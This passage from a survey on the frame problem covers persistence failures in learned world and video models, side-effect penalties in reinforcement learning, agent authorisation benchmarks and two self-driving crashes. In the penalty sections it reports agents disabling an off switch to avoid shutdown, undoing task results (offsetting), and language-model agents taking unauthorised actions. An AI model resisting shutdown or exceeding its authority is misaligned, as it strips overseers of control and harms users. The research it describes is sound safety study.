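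While the target is far away, PILCO's cost function favours uncertain outcomes, because they might turn out to be close to the target. This makes the robot explore, which is useful for a pole on a cart but could be disastrous on a shared computer. The variance also covers only the numbers in the state. If those numbers leave out the payroll program, deleting `rates.dat` can look just like a thousand earlier deletions, and the model will predict its effects with low variance.

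A plain neural network that predicts changes lacks even this warning, because it outputs no variance. Far from its training data, its predicted change may be close to zero or very large. Designers can get a rough substitute for the variance by training several networks and measuring how much their predictions differ.

### When copying is almost always right

A model with no built-in bias toward persistence can learn one from its training data. Suppose a dynamics model for the shared computer trains on 10,000 transitions, and the payroll program stops in 50 of them. A model that always predicts no change in the program's status is right in the other 9,950.

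Suppose also that 60 of the transitions involve deleting a file that the program links to, and that these include all 50 stops. In the other ten, the program found another copy of the file. Three possible models would score as follows:

| Model | Stops it predicts, out of 50 | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always copies the old status | 0 | 0 | 99.5% |
| Recognises most stops from unreliable clues | 40 | 100 | 98.9% |
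| Predicts a stop whenever a linked file disappears | 50 | 10 | 99.9% |

The model in the middle row would be much more useful than the copier to anyone worried about payroll, but it has the lowest accuracy. The model in the last row has learned the right law, yet it is only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the copier. A model can therefore learn the law through training, but doing so improves its accuracy very little, especially if it also has to predict thousands of other fluents.

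The model's predictions depend partly on the training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. A loss based on the logarithm of the probability, like the score for Pasula and colleagues' rules, heavily penalises a model that treats a stop as impossible, so it would at least teach the model to give each transition a 0.5% chance of a stop. But a planner that uses only the most likely outcome will still predict no change every time. A simple check is to measure accuracy separately on the 50 transitions in which the program stopped, where the copier scores zero.

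Juba (2012), in *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics*, treated frame axioms as rules that are true often enough to be worth learning, though not strictly true. He also showed that if a conclusion depends on several rules, its chance of being wrong can be as high as the sum of theirs. A plan that relies on 20 persistence rules, each wrong 0.5% of the time, could fail in 10% of cases. Guaranteeing a lower failure rate would require more information about when the rules fail.

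Video prediction has a similar imbalance. A 480 by 832 image has almost 400,000 pixels, and an object 45 pixels square fills about 0.5% of them. If the training loss averages the error over all pixels and the camera is still, a model can get most of the frame right by copying the previous one. Once the camera turns away, the object fills no pixels, and a mistake about it doesn't add to the loss until the camera turns back. Driving systems that learn by imitating people have a related problem, because the right action is usually the one they have just taken.

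### What a model leaves out

Predicting every pixel or file takes a lot of computation, much of it on details that do not affect the task. Many methods therefore learn a latent state, a compressed summary of the observations, and predict only how that state will change. MuZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2019, learned to predict rewards and good moves without reconstructing the board.

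In 2020 Christopher Grimm and colleagues defined a standard for such models called value equivalence. For a chosen set of policies, or ways of acting, and a chosen set of functions that assign values to states, the model must give the same answer as the real world to this calculation:

> immediate reward + γ × expected value of the next state

The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the disk agent's reward is the number of gigabytes it frees. Deleting `rates.dat` earns as much as deleting an unused log file of the same size. If the payroll program has no effect on free space, a model that leaves it out can be perfectly value-equivalent. More training will not correct the omission, because it is not an error by this standard.

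Another approach represents only what the agent can control. In 2022 Alex Lamb and colleagues called this the control-endogenous latent state. Their method shows a network two observations some steps apart and trains it to identify the first action the agent took after the earlier observation. The network discards information that does not help with this task, such as people moving in the background. The method assumes that what is discarded changes independently of the agent's actions.

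These methods would lose different information on the shared computer. Value equivalence could drop the payroll program, because the reward does not depend on it. A summary of what the agent controls could keep the program, since the agent can stop it by deleting a file, but might drop that a colleague is editing `survey.csv`, because the agent has no influence over the colleague's editing.

A model of this sort makes no prediction about the missing fluent. But when the agent compares two plans, the result is the same as if it had assumed the fluent would persist, because a difference in that fluent cannot count against either plan. Observing the world again does not help an agent whose summary discards the evidence about the fluent, because it would end up with the same summary each time.

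### Processes that stop when nobody is looking

A video world model generates a scene frame by frame as a user or agent moves the camera or acts. Developers hope to use such models to train agents and to try out decisions before making them. As the generated world gets larger, more of it is out of view at any moment, and in 2026 researchers published several tests of whether objects persist out of view and, separately, whether processes continue there.

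Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, introduced STEVO-Bench, a test with 225 tasks involving processes such as a match burning or water filling a cup. The model gets an opening image and has to start the process, interrupt the view and then show the scene again. Some models interrupt the view by putting an object in front of the camera or turning off the lights. Others follow instructions to turn the camera away and back. Ma and colleagues discarded videos in which the process never started or the interruption failed, and used an automatic judge to examine the rest.

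A strict persistence rule would freeze every process and preserve every object. The first row of this table shows what it would score:

| Model | Process advanced while hidden | Objects and scene stayed consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Strict persistence rule | 0% | 100% |
| HY-WorldPlay | 0% | 88.2% |
| GEN3C | 0% | 82.4% |
| LingBot-World | 3.4% | 76.3% |
| Genie 3 | 2.9% | 27.3% |
| Sora 2 Pro | 13.1% | 69.7% |
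| Veo 3 | 17.4% | 66.5% |

HY-WorldPlay and GEN3C, which both follow camera instructions, come closest to the rule. When Ma and colleagues left the process in full view, it advanced in 84.6% of the videos from Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro, so the models cannot simply have learned that things stay the same. For hidden processes, the combined figure was 17.4%. This does not match the separate results for the two models, but the drop is large either way. In one example, an air mattress with an open valve deflates normally until the lights go out, then stops deflating.

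Duan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *LiveWorld*, attributed the freezing to how these models store the past. A typical model generates each frame from earlier frames and the camera's position. If the camera turns away from a dog that is eating, the model's memory contains a picture of the dog mid-bite. No part of the program updates that picture, so the model retrieves it when the camera returns.

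Ma and colleagues suspected the training data. To get varied camera movements, developers often train on computer-generated scenes in which only the camera moves, so a model may learn to associate camera movement with a still world. Consistent with this, when models did keep a process going, they often failed to follow the camera instructions. In one video, the user told the camera to turn right during a rocket launch, but it followed the rocket. No one has directly tested either explanation by retraining the same model on different data.

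*Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in WRBench, a larger test with 9,600 videos from 23 models. In one task, a cat starts to jump onto a bed, the camera turns away, and the cat should be on the bed when the camera returns. Only 2,073 videos contained a return clear enough to judge, partly because some models kept the object on screen. Kling v2.6 produced such a return in 3.3% of its videos and Gen3C in 73%.

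Among the usable returns, objects tended to reappear in the state they were in when the camera left them. The models had more trouble with changes in place, such as folding or tipping over, than with changes of position. Gen3C, which stores a three-dimensional record of the surfaces it has seen, scored 0.711 out of 1 on the state of objects that had moved and 0.559 on those that had changed in place. Larger models were not reliably better. The Wan model's score for returning objects fell from 0.66 at 1.3 billion parameters to 0.62 at 14 billion.

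### A test with a different result

*WorldMemBench* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) scored models separately on static content, with 200 cases, and on events, with 60. Of nine models, HY-WorldPlay was the best at preserving people, objects and surroundings on all seven measures. But it scored 0.294 out of 1 on events, while LingBot-World scored 0.808.

Most of HY-WorldPlay's low score comes from events that never started, rather than from freezing. Events started in only 31.7% of its videos, and an event that never started scored zero on every question. Excluding those cases, HY-WorldPlay scored about 93% overall and about 92% on whether the event had progressed by the time the camera returned, yet it scored 0% for progress in STEVO-Bench. LingBot-World's results conflict in the same way, with 0.775 for progress on this benchmark and 3.4% in STEVO-Bench.

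Timing may explain part of the difference. Ma and colleagues rejected videos in which the process had finished before the interruption, while Zhou and colleagues required only that the event visibly start before the camera left. If a glass tips over and spills while still in view, the model only has to preserve the spill to pass, so persistence helps it. The judges also differed. Ma and colleagues counted a process as having advanced only when three separate checks agreed.

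Both groups compared their automatic judges with people. Ma and colleagues' judge agreed with human raters 79.5% of the time on whether a process had advanced, slightly more often than the raters agreed with one another. This agreement doesn't show how accurately the judges assess hidden movement. *World Observer* (2026) objects that judges of this type decide whether an object's return looks natural but cannot check where the object should have gone while out of view.

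### Objects that vanish or change

The models also made many errors in these tests that a persistence rule would prevent. In STEVO-Bench, a rectangular sponge was round when it reappeared. Genie 3 kept the scene consistent in barely a quarter of its videos, although it almost never advanced the hidden process. In WRBench, objects vanished, smeared or split into duplicates during the interval. These models omitted real changes and introduced false ones, sometimes in the same video, so they had not learned a uniform persistence assumption.

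Objects that survive one interruption may not survive several. Zhou and colleagues had the camera turn away and back three times, and compared each return with the original view. Between the first and third returns, the average score across the nine models fell by 0.229 for objects' appearance and by 0.217 for people's identity. Part of the decline came from the camera returning to slightly the wrong angle, but scores for the surroundings also fell when it returned correctly.

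Dean and Kanazawa's survivor functions also treated old information as less reliable, with good reason, since a truck that arrived hours ago may have left. In the video models, old information becomes less reliable at least partly because each new stretch of video builds on earlier generated video, including its mistakes. A vase can therefore lose its shape even if nothing in the scene would have affected it. *SceneMemBench* (2026) separates these mistakes from failures of memory by using two versions of its test. In one, the model receives the correct earlier video and generates only the return. In the other, it generates everything from the opening image.

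### Keeping the hidden part of the world running

Better memory for appearances does not fix the freezing and may make it worse. Ma and colleagues found that VMem, a model with a separate memory for earlier views, recalled the opening image accurately but did not continue the process. Zhou and colleagues got a more encouraging result by limiting the earlier frames LingBot-World-v2 could use to recent ones and those relevant to the current view. The model's score for the progress of events rose from 0.667 to 0.725, but its score for objects' appearance fell from 0.564 to 0.531.

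Duan and colleagues instead gave their model, LiveWorld, a part that updates what the camera cannot see. The model stores the background as a fixed three-dimensional scene. For each person or animal the camera has passed, a "monitor" keeps generating video from a fixed position, so a dog can finish its meal while the camera is elsewhere. When the camera returns, the model combines the background with the monitor's latest output.

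They tested this on 400 camera paths through 100 scenes. When the camera first returned to its original position, 59.1% of an automatic judge's checks matched the scripted events, compared with 18.5% without the monitors. The background was almost equally accurate in both cases. The monitors also helped objects persist. In a separate test with two events at once, people found the main event's subject on the return in 92% of videos with monitors and 40% without. A text instruction added the second event's subject partway through, and people found that subject in 70% of videos with monitors and 39% without.

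*Evolve in Panorama, Render in View* (2026) describes a method that generates the whole surroundings as a panorama and then cuts out the part the camera faces. A process stays in the panorama when the camera turns away, so the model does not have to resume it from a stored picture. *MemoBench* (Chen et al., 2026) provides another 360 cases for testing such methods, in which objects leave the view and should return in a changed state.

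LiveWorld's monitors depend on information an agent often lacks. Each one follows a text description of what a person or animal will do next, so the system needs information, or a guess, about which events to continue. It can run only three monitors at a time and drops the one farthest from the camera when it needs another. It creates monitors only for things the camera has already seen. If a colleague walks in while the camera is turned away, LiveWorld has no monitor for them and treats the room as empty until the camera turns back.

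## Side-effect penalties and the choice of reference state, 2016–2026

An agent can predict a harm correctly and still cause it, as in Weld and Etzioni's story of a softbot that deletes irreplaceable LaTeX files to free disk space. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described the same problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from experience which actions earn the most reward. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase of water in its path. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could damage many other things, such as the walls or an electrical socket. They wrote that an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment".

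*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) observed that an objective function focused on one aspect of the environment may implicitly express indifference to the others, and added in a footnote that this seemed related to the frame problem. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) explained that the designer of a reward, like someone writing an action model, must cover what should stay the same as well as what should change.

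But the two have different defaults. An action model assumes that whatever it does not mention stays the same, while an objective treats whatever it does not mention as unimportant. For the disk agent, the possibilities are:

| | The objective protects the thing that changes | The objective does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| The action model predicts the change | The agent can avoid the harm | The agent predicts the harm and goes ahead, as with the LaTeX files |
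| The action model omits the change | The agent causes the harm by mistake, as when a `dont-disturb` constraint protects the payroll program but the model of `delete` lacks the law about linked files | The agent has neither a prediction of the harm nor a reason to avoid it |

`rates.dat` belongs in the bottom right cell under the original order to free 50 gigabytes. Since 2016, researchers have mostly worked on the objective, looking for a general penalty that would protect vases and payroll programs without anyone having to list them.

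### Reward minus a penalty for change

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave the general form of such a penalty:

> total reward = task reward − β × deviation of the current state from a reference state

The number β sets how heavily deviation counts. With a suitable β, a robot would walk around a vase, because that takes only a few extra steps, but would still break eggs to make an omelette, because it has no other way to make one.

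The simplest reference is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction reference is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since then. The stepwise inaction reference, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action. On the shared computer, they differ as follows:

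| Reference | Does the agent pay for a file that a colleague adds? | How long does it pay for a file that it moves itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Yes | At every later step |
| Inaction | No | At every later step |
| Stepwise inaction | No | Once |

Penalizing side effects relative to the starting state turns the prediction that things will stay the same into a goal of keeping them the same. This would be harmless if the agent were the only source of change, but otherwise the penalty also applies to every change the agent didn't cause. Amodei and colleagues called this approach "very naive", because the agent would resist natural changes and other people's actions.

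### Two conveyor belts

Krakovna and colleagues tested the reference states in gridworlds, simulations in which an agent moves between squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry person, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and can get there just as quickly without knocking the dish off the belt. In the other, the belt carries a vase that will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns 50 points for removing it.

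They scored behaviour from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the best, and averaged the scores over 20 training runs. These are the results for their main measure of deviation, relative reachability, in the version that also penalises reversible changes:

| Reference | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Starting state | 0: the agent takes the sushi off the belt | Near 1 |
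| Inaction | Near 1 | 0: the agent rescues the vase, then puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | Near 1 | Near 1 |

An agent with no penalty does well in both worlds, so the penalties cause the failures. A person eating the sushi makes an irreversible change, and a penalty measured against the starting state counts that change against the agent as if the agent had caused it. The agent therefore stops the person from eating.

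Shah and colleagues tested agents in a room where a toy train runs around a track and breaks if a robot steps on it. One agent was penalized whenever any feature of the room, including the train's position, differed from its starting value. It immediately broke the train, which stopped it from moving.

To illustrate the vase failure with numbers, suppose an episode lasts 20 steps and the vase will break at step 3 if the agent does nothing. The agent can take the vase off the belt at step 1 and earn 50 points. If it then puts the vase back, the vase breaks at step 5. Let β be 2, and let the deviation be 1 at every step when the real and reference states differ in whether the vase is broken. For the stepwise reference, the deviation is 1 whenever an action changes whether the vase will eventually break.

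| Behaviour | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the vase and leave it | 50 − 0 = 50 | 50 − 36 = 14 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Remove the vase, then put it back | 50 − 32 = 18 | 50 − 4 = 46 | 50 − 4 = 46 |
| Do nothing | 0 − 36 = −36 | 0 | 0 |

Under the inaction reference, the vase is broken from step 3 onward, so the agent incurs a penalty for every step in which it is still intact. Leaving the vase safe earns 50 − 18β and putting it back earns 50 − 2β, so putting it back is better for any positive β. Researchers call this behavior offsetting. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) had already warned that an agent might restore the default outcome after achieving its goal.

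The stepwise reference removes the incentive because the agent is penalized for the rescue only once. However, the agent has to look ahead. If it put a vase on a moving belt and compared only the states one moment later, the vase would be intact whether or not it had acted. By the time the vase broke, the reference would also contain a broken vase, so the agent would never be penalized for breaking it.

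### Measuring the deviation

An obvious measure of deviation is how hard it would be to get back to the reference state. But once an agent has broken one vase it can never get back, so the penalty is already at its maximum and breaking a hundred more costs nothing. Relative reachability instead considers every state the agent might want to reach:

> R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps from state x to state y
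>
> deviation = the average, over all states s, of max(R(reference; s) − R(current; s), 0)

If γ is 1, R is the chance of ever reaching y. With γ below 1, distant states count as less reachable, so an action can incur a penalty even if the agent could reverse it.

Suppose a state records only which of ten files exist, and the agent can delete files but not recreate them. The agent can reach all 1,024 states at the start but only 512 after one deletion, so with γ at 1 the deviation from the inaction reference is 0.5. After a second deletion it is 0.75. The deviation therefore grows as more files are lost, but it is the same whether the agent deletes a worthless log or `rates.dat`, and deleting the tenth file raises it only from 0.998 to 0.999. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving more weight to the states people value, which could address both problems if somebody supplied the weights.

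Turner and colleagues replaced states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them:

> penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|
>
> total reward = task reward − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect under auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, and λ has the same role as β. The division makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards.

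The auxiliary goals do not have to include anything the designer cares about. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in their gridworlds. They attributed this to correlations between goals, since pushing a crate into a corner or breaking expensive equipment makes many goals harder to achieve.

The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses to handle cases where someone is about to switch the agent off. An agent that disables its off switch can pursue every auxiliary goal better than one that is switched off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage disabling the switch. The full method passed all five of Turner and colleagues' tests, but a version that penalised only losses failed the off-switch test. A version with an inaction reference rescued a vase and then put it back, and one with a starting-state reference blocked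 a moving pallet.

How far ahead the penalty compares outcomes also matters. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which earns 1 point per step, and the discount factor γ is 0.996. Disabling the off-switch now has a value of 250 points. Doing nothing now has a value of 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is only 1 point before scaling, even though the action prevents a shutdown. A version that learned its values by trial and error and made only this one-step comparison failed the off-switch test.

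### When doing nothing is not harmless

The stepwise reference prevents offsetting even when people would want it. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discussed an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce that penalty. Similarly, if the disk agent stopped the payroll program to compress its data, it would have no incentive to start the program again. Weld and Etzioni's `restore` constraint handled such cases by checking the condition only at the end of the plan.

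Lindner and colleagues argued that an agent should undo steps it took only as a means to its task, such as opening the door, but not the results the task was meant to achieve, such as an intact vase. None of the reference states distinguishes between the two. Krakovna's group had proposed allowing all offsetting and rewarding the agent for every state in which the task remains complete. Lindner and colleagues objected that this would give the agent a reason to avoid being switched off, since it would keep earning reward after finishing the task.

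Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, it crashes. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that an agent penalized relative to this reference state would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash spills the coffee too. Continuing to follow the road might be a safer reference, but someone would have to define the equivalent for each new task.

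Another difficulty is that in many environments small actions have large, unpredictable consequences. If any movement eventually changes the weather, every action produces a large deviation. A high β then stops the agent from acting at all, while a low β fails to prevent real harm. Lindner and colleagues noted that better prediction makes this worse, because the agent foresees more of the harmless differences.

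### Side effects in symbolic planning

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), by Toryn Klassen, Sheila McIlraith and two co-authors, brought the problem back to STRIPS. McIlraith had earlier worked on deriving indirect effects. The paper defines a fluent side effect as any fluent that a plan changes although the goal does not require the change. In effect, this makes the starting state the reference, a choice Klassen and his colleagues considered less naive in classical planning because no one else acts there.

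One method finds the plan with the fewest side effects by adding bookkeeping steps to an ordinary planning problem. After reaching the goal, the planner must check off every fluent that the goal does not mention. Checking off a changed fluent adds a penalty of 1 and checking off an unchanged one adds nothing, so the complete plan with the lowest total penalty has the fewest side effects.

Their main example is a robot truck that leaks oil on every square it touches. It has to reach a factory, but a beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. Neither animal can cross oil, and the truck can clean only three squares. The planner can minimise changed fluents, animal goals that become impossible, or particular routes that stop working:

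| What the planner minimises | Fluents changed | Animal routes that stop working, out of 3 | Animal goals that become impossible, out of 3 | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 seconds |
| Changed fluents | 13 | 3 | 3 | 20.2 seconds |
| Failed routes | Not reported | 1 | Not reported | 6.5 seconds |
| Impossible goals | Not reported | Not reported | 1 | 38.0 seconds |

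Minimising the number of changed fluents made the truck tidier but helped neither animal. It worked better in one storage problem, where it reduced the number of impossible goals from two to zero. This method treats all changes as equally bad, but the other two methods need a list of what other agents may want to do.

That list matters because other agents may not be able to do what the acting agent can. Klassen and colleagues observed that when a tall robot puts a tool on a high shelf, it can still reach the tool but shorter agents cannot. *Be Considerate* (2021) makes the same point in reinforcement learning and adds that an effect may be good for one agent and bad for another.

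### What people have left alone

Shah and colleagues looked for evidence of what people want in the state of the world before the agent acts. If a room that people have used for years contains an unbroken vase, they have probably been avoiding it. The method considers possible sets of preferences, written θ, and asks how likely each would have been to produce the room the robot finds:

> probability of the current state given θ = the sum, over every possible past that ends in this state, of the probability of that past if the person had preferences θ

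The method chooses the θ with the highest probability and adds the resulting reward to the one the designer specified. In the toy-train room, it inferred that people did not want the train broken but did not mind where on the track it was, so the robot left the train running. In another room, the robot inferred from two apples in a basket that its owner wanted apples picked, and it picked some without being told to. Shah and colleagues were unsure whether this was desirable, because the robot might pursue an inferred task instead of the one it was given.

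Like the starting-state reference, the method relies on the world as the agent finds it, so Krakovna and colleagues expected it to interfere with outside changes. The toy-train result goes against this expectation, although Shah and colleagues had told the robot exactly how the train moved.

The method could protect `rates.dat` without any law connecting it to payroll. If people have cleared out old files every year and always spared this one, somebody probably wants it. But this inference works only if people have had the opportunity to do damage. When Shah and colleagues placed a vase far from the person's known route, the method learned almost nothing about vases, and the robot broke it. Similarly, the method would learn little about a file in a folder that nobody has ever cleaned out. The robot did avoid the distant vase when it was uncertain where the person had started, because some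 possible routes then passed the vase.

The original method needs a correct model of the environment, hand-written features and few enough states to list. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) removed some of these requirements by training networks to summarise states and infer the actions that led to them. In a physics simulator, an agent learned a specific skill from a single state of another agent performing it.

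### Effects the model leaves out

The main objection to all these penalties is that they can compare only states the agent's model can represent. Suppose one of the disk agent's auxiliary goals is worth 1 point if the payroll program runs at the end of the month. Without the law about linked files, the agent computes:

> predicted penalty for deleting `rates.dat` = |1 − 1| = 0
>
> true penalty = |0 − 1| = 1

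The model predicts a working payroll program in every case, so the penalty is zero whichever reference state is used, and raising λ does not change it. The conveyor-belt experiments did not test this problem, because Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of the environment to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing.

In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise distinguished two versions of the problem. A model may have no fluent for the harm, as when a learned model discards whatever does not affect reward. Or it may have the fluent but wrongly predict that the action cannot change it, as in the payroll example.

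Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, 2020) considered such gaps inevitable, partly because of the ramification and qualification problems. They noted that a side effect can occur even when the objective is right. For instance, self-driving cars in Boston stopped for seagulls standing in the road. The rule against hitting obstacles was sensible, but the cars lacked the knowledge that edging forward would make the birds fly away.

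A penalty can still give some protection if the model includes a different effect of the same action. The model of `delete` predicts that `rates.dat` will be gone for good, so relative reachability penalises the deletion. Moving the file to the second disk is reversible and incurs little or no penalty. The agent would therefore prefer to move it, and if the payroll program then failed, somebody could put the file back.

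Klassen, McIlraith and Muise wanted models to include more of an action's effects than any one task needs. A general-purpose learned model might contain fluents the user never thought of, and a planner could then avoid changing them. This helps only if the model learns those effects from its training data.

People can supply some of the information that an agent's model lacks. The agent can ask which features it may change, though only about features it represents. It can also offer several different plans. A user who knows about the payroll link and has time to read the plans may reject the one that deletes `rates.dat`, even though the model predicts no harm from it.

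Saisubramanian and colleagues favoured having the agent learn from feedback when the harms are less serious. The agent may never observe the side effect, only a penalty from a person. It learns which actions to avoid, subject to a set limit on how much worse it may do its task. The researchers did not recommend this where safety is critical, because the task still takes priority. They also described people changing the environment to suit the agent. On the shared computer, an administrator could make `rates.dat` impossible to delete, which would protect the file whatever the agent predicted.

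Klassen, McIlraith and Muise also suggested extending execution monitoring to side effects, which PLANEX ignored. But a monitor can detect a failure only after the action that caused it.

### Penalties and tests for language-model agents

Attainable utility preservation needs a value for every auxiliary goal, which is hard to compute for an agent that works through email and files. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces these values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ as the agent works to guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This limit does not prevent any particular outcome, so it is better suited to frequent small errors than to the loss of an irreplaceable file.

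Other systems block risky actions outright. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes one, POLAR, that stops an agent from using tools in ways that are hard to reverse, and another that checks labels describing what each tool can do. It also cites a census of 98,291 tools in which such labels were common but too coarse to show what a particular use would do. For example, a label stating that a tool deletes files would be the same whether the tool was about to delete `rates.dat` or a temporary file.

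*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often language-model agents do things the user did not authorise, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person. It tests 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A fixed program checks the record of each run for whether the agent met the goal and whether it stayed within its authority.

| Runs | Share with an unauthorised action |
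|---|---|
| All 2,211 | 15.2% |
| Tasks with an ambiguous request | 38.8% |
| Tasks with other kinds of trap | 8.4% on average |
| Runs that met the user's goal | 12.8% |

A test that checked only the goal would have counted the runs in the last row as complete successes. The rate was about twice as high when items depended on one another or the task involved several tools as when the items were independent. This pattern would be expected if agents overlook indirect effects, but requests for such tasks can also be misread in more ways, and ambiguity was the largest source of error.

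The benchmark compares each agent's actions with what the user authorised, rather than with a starting state or inaction. This avoids penalising agents for outside changes or for doing their task. However, somebody has to define the limits for each task in advance, which general penalties were meant to make unnecessary. If a user had authorised the disk agent to delete old files, deleting `rates.dat` would pass the check unless the person who wrote the task already knew about the payroll program.

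## Driving systems: objects assumed still and cars that stay stopped, 2018–2023

A self-driving car has to predict where nearby people and vehicles will be over the next few seconds. Engineers can write the prediction rules themselves, including a default assumption for objects the car has little information about. They can also train a network to imitate recorded driving, and the network may learn a default that nobody wrote. In 2018, a written default led a test car to treat a walking woman as stationary. A year later, researchers described a learned default that kept cars from starting again after a stop.

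### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an employee in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains how the software made its predictions.

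The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, usually had the goal of continuing along it. But whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using that object's earlier positions. Objects classified as "other" also had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

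The woman's classification kept changing:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Continues along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Continues along the lane to the car's left |
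| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly ahead |

At 1.5 seconds, the software planned to steer around her to the right. That might have worked if she had been standing still, but she was walking from left to right. By 1.2 seconds the plan was no longer possible.

The sensors had detected her for more than five seconds, but the software lacked information about her movement. Calculating a velocity takes at least two positions, and each time the software reclassified her, it had only one. It then assumed that she would stay where she was. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, a person covers about 7 metres in five seconds, roughly the width of two lanes. If the software had kept her earlier positions and assumed that her velocity would persist, it would probably have predicted that she was about to enter the car's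 lane. As with Fodor's fridgeons, the result depends on which fluents the designer chooses to hold constant.

The predictions at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds were wrong for another reason. By then the software had two readings with the same classification, but it assigned her the goal of travelling along the lane like the rest of the traffic. It could not assign the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk, even to an object it correctly classified as a pedestrian. It could predict such a crossing only from a pedestrian's observed velocity, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

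### What the board blamed

The prediction rule was only one of several failures. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Her account was streaming a television show at the time. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

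The board also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its operators poorly and lacking measures to keep them attentive, and it attributed all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it named were the woman's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators had training in handling people who cross outside crosswalks.

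Braking could still have helped after the predictions failed. But when the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid reacting to false alarms. The software was also designed not to brake hard if doing so could no longer prevent a collision, so it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at about 39 miles per hour.

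Volvo had built emergency braking into the car, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had removed a layer of protection.

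### A pedestrian under the car in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, and drove about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise (2024) released an analysis it had commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent. Stanford CIS (2024) cautioned that the published analysis was heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants.

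According to Exponent, the software tracked the woman accurately until the first car hit her, but only intermittently after that. Just before the second impact, the lidar sensors used for tracking could pick up only her raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane. When the car detected a collision, it used its latest tracking information to determine where the impact had occurred. That information was wrong, so the car recorded a collision with its side instead of its front.

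A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision triggered a move to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the edge, so the software did not classify the spot as a suitable place to stop. The car set off again 1.83 seconds after hitting the woman and reached 7.7 miles per hour. It stopped only because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a fault.

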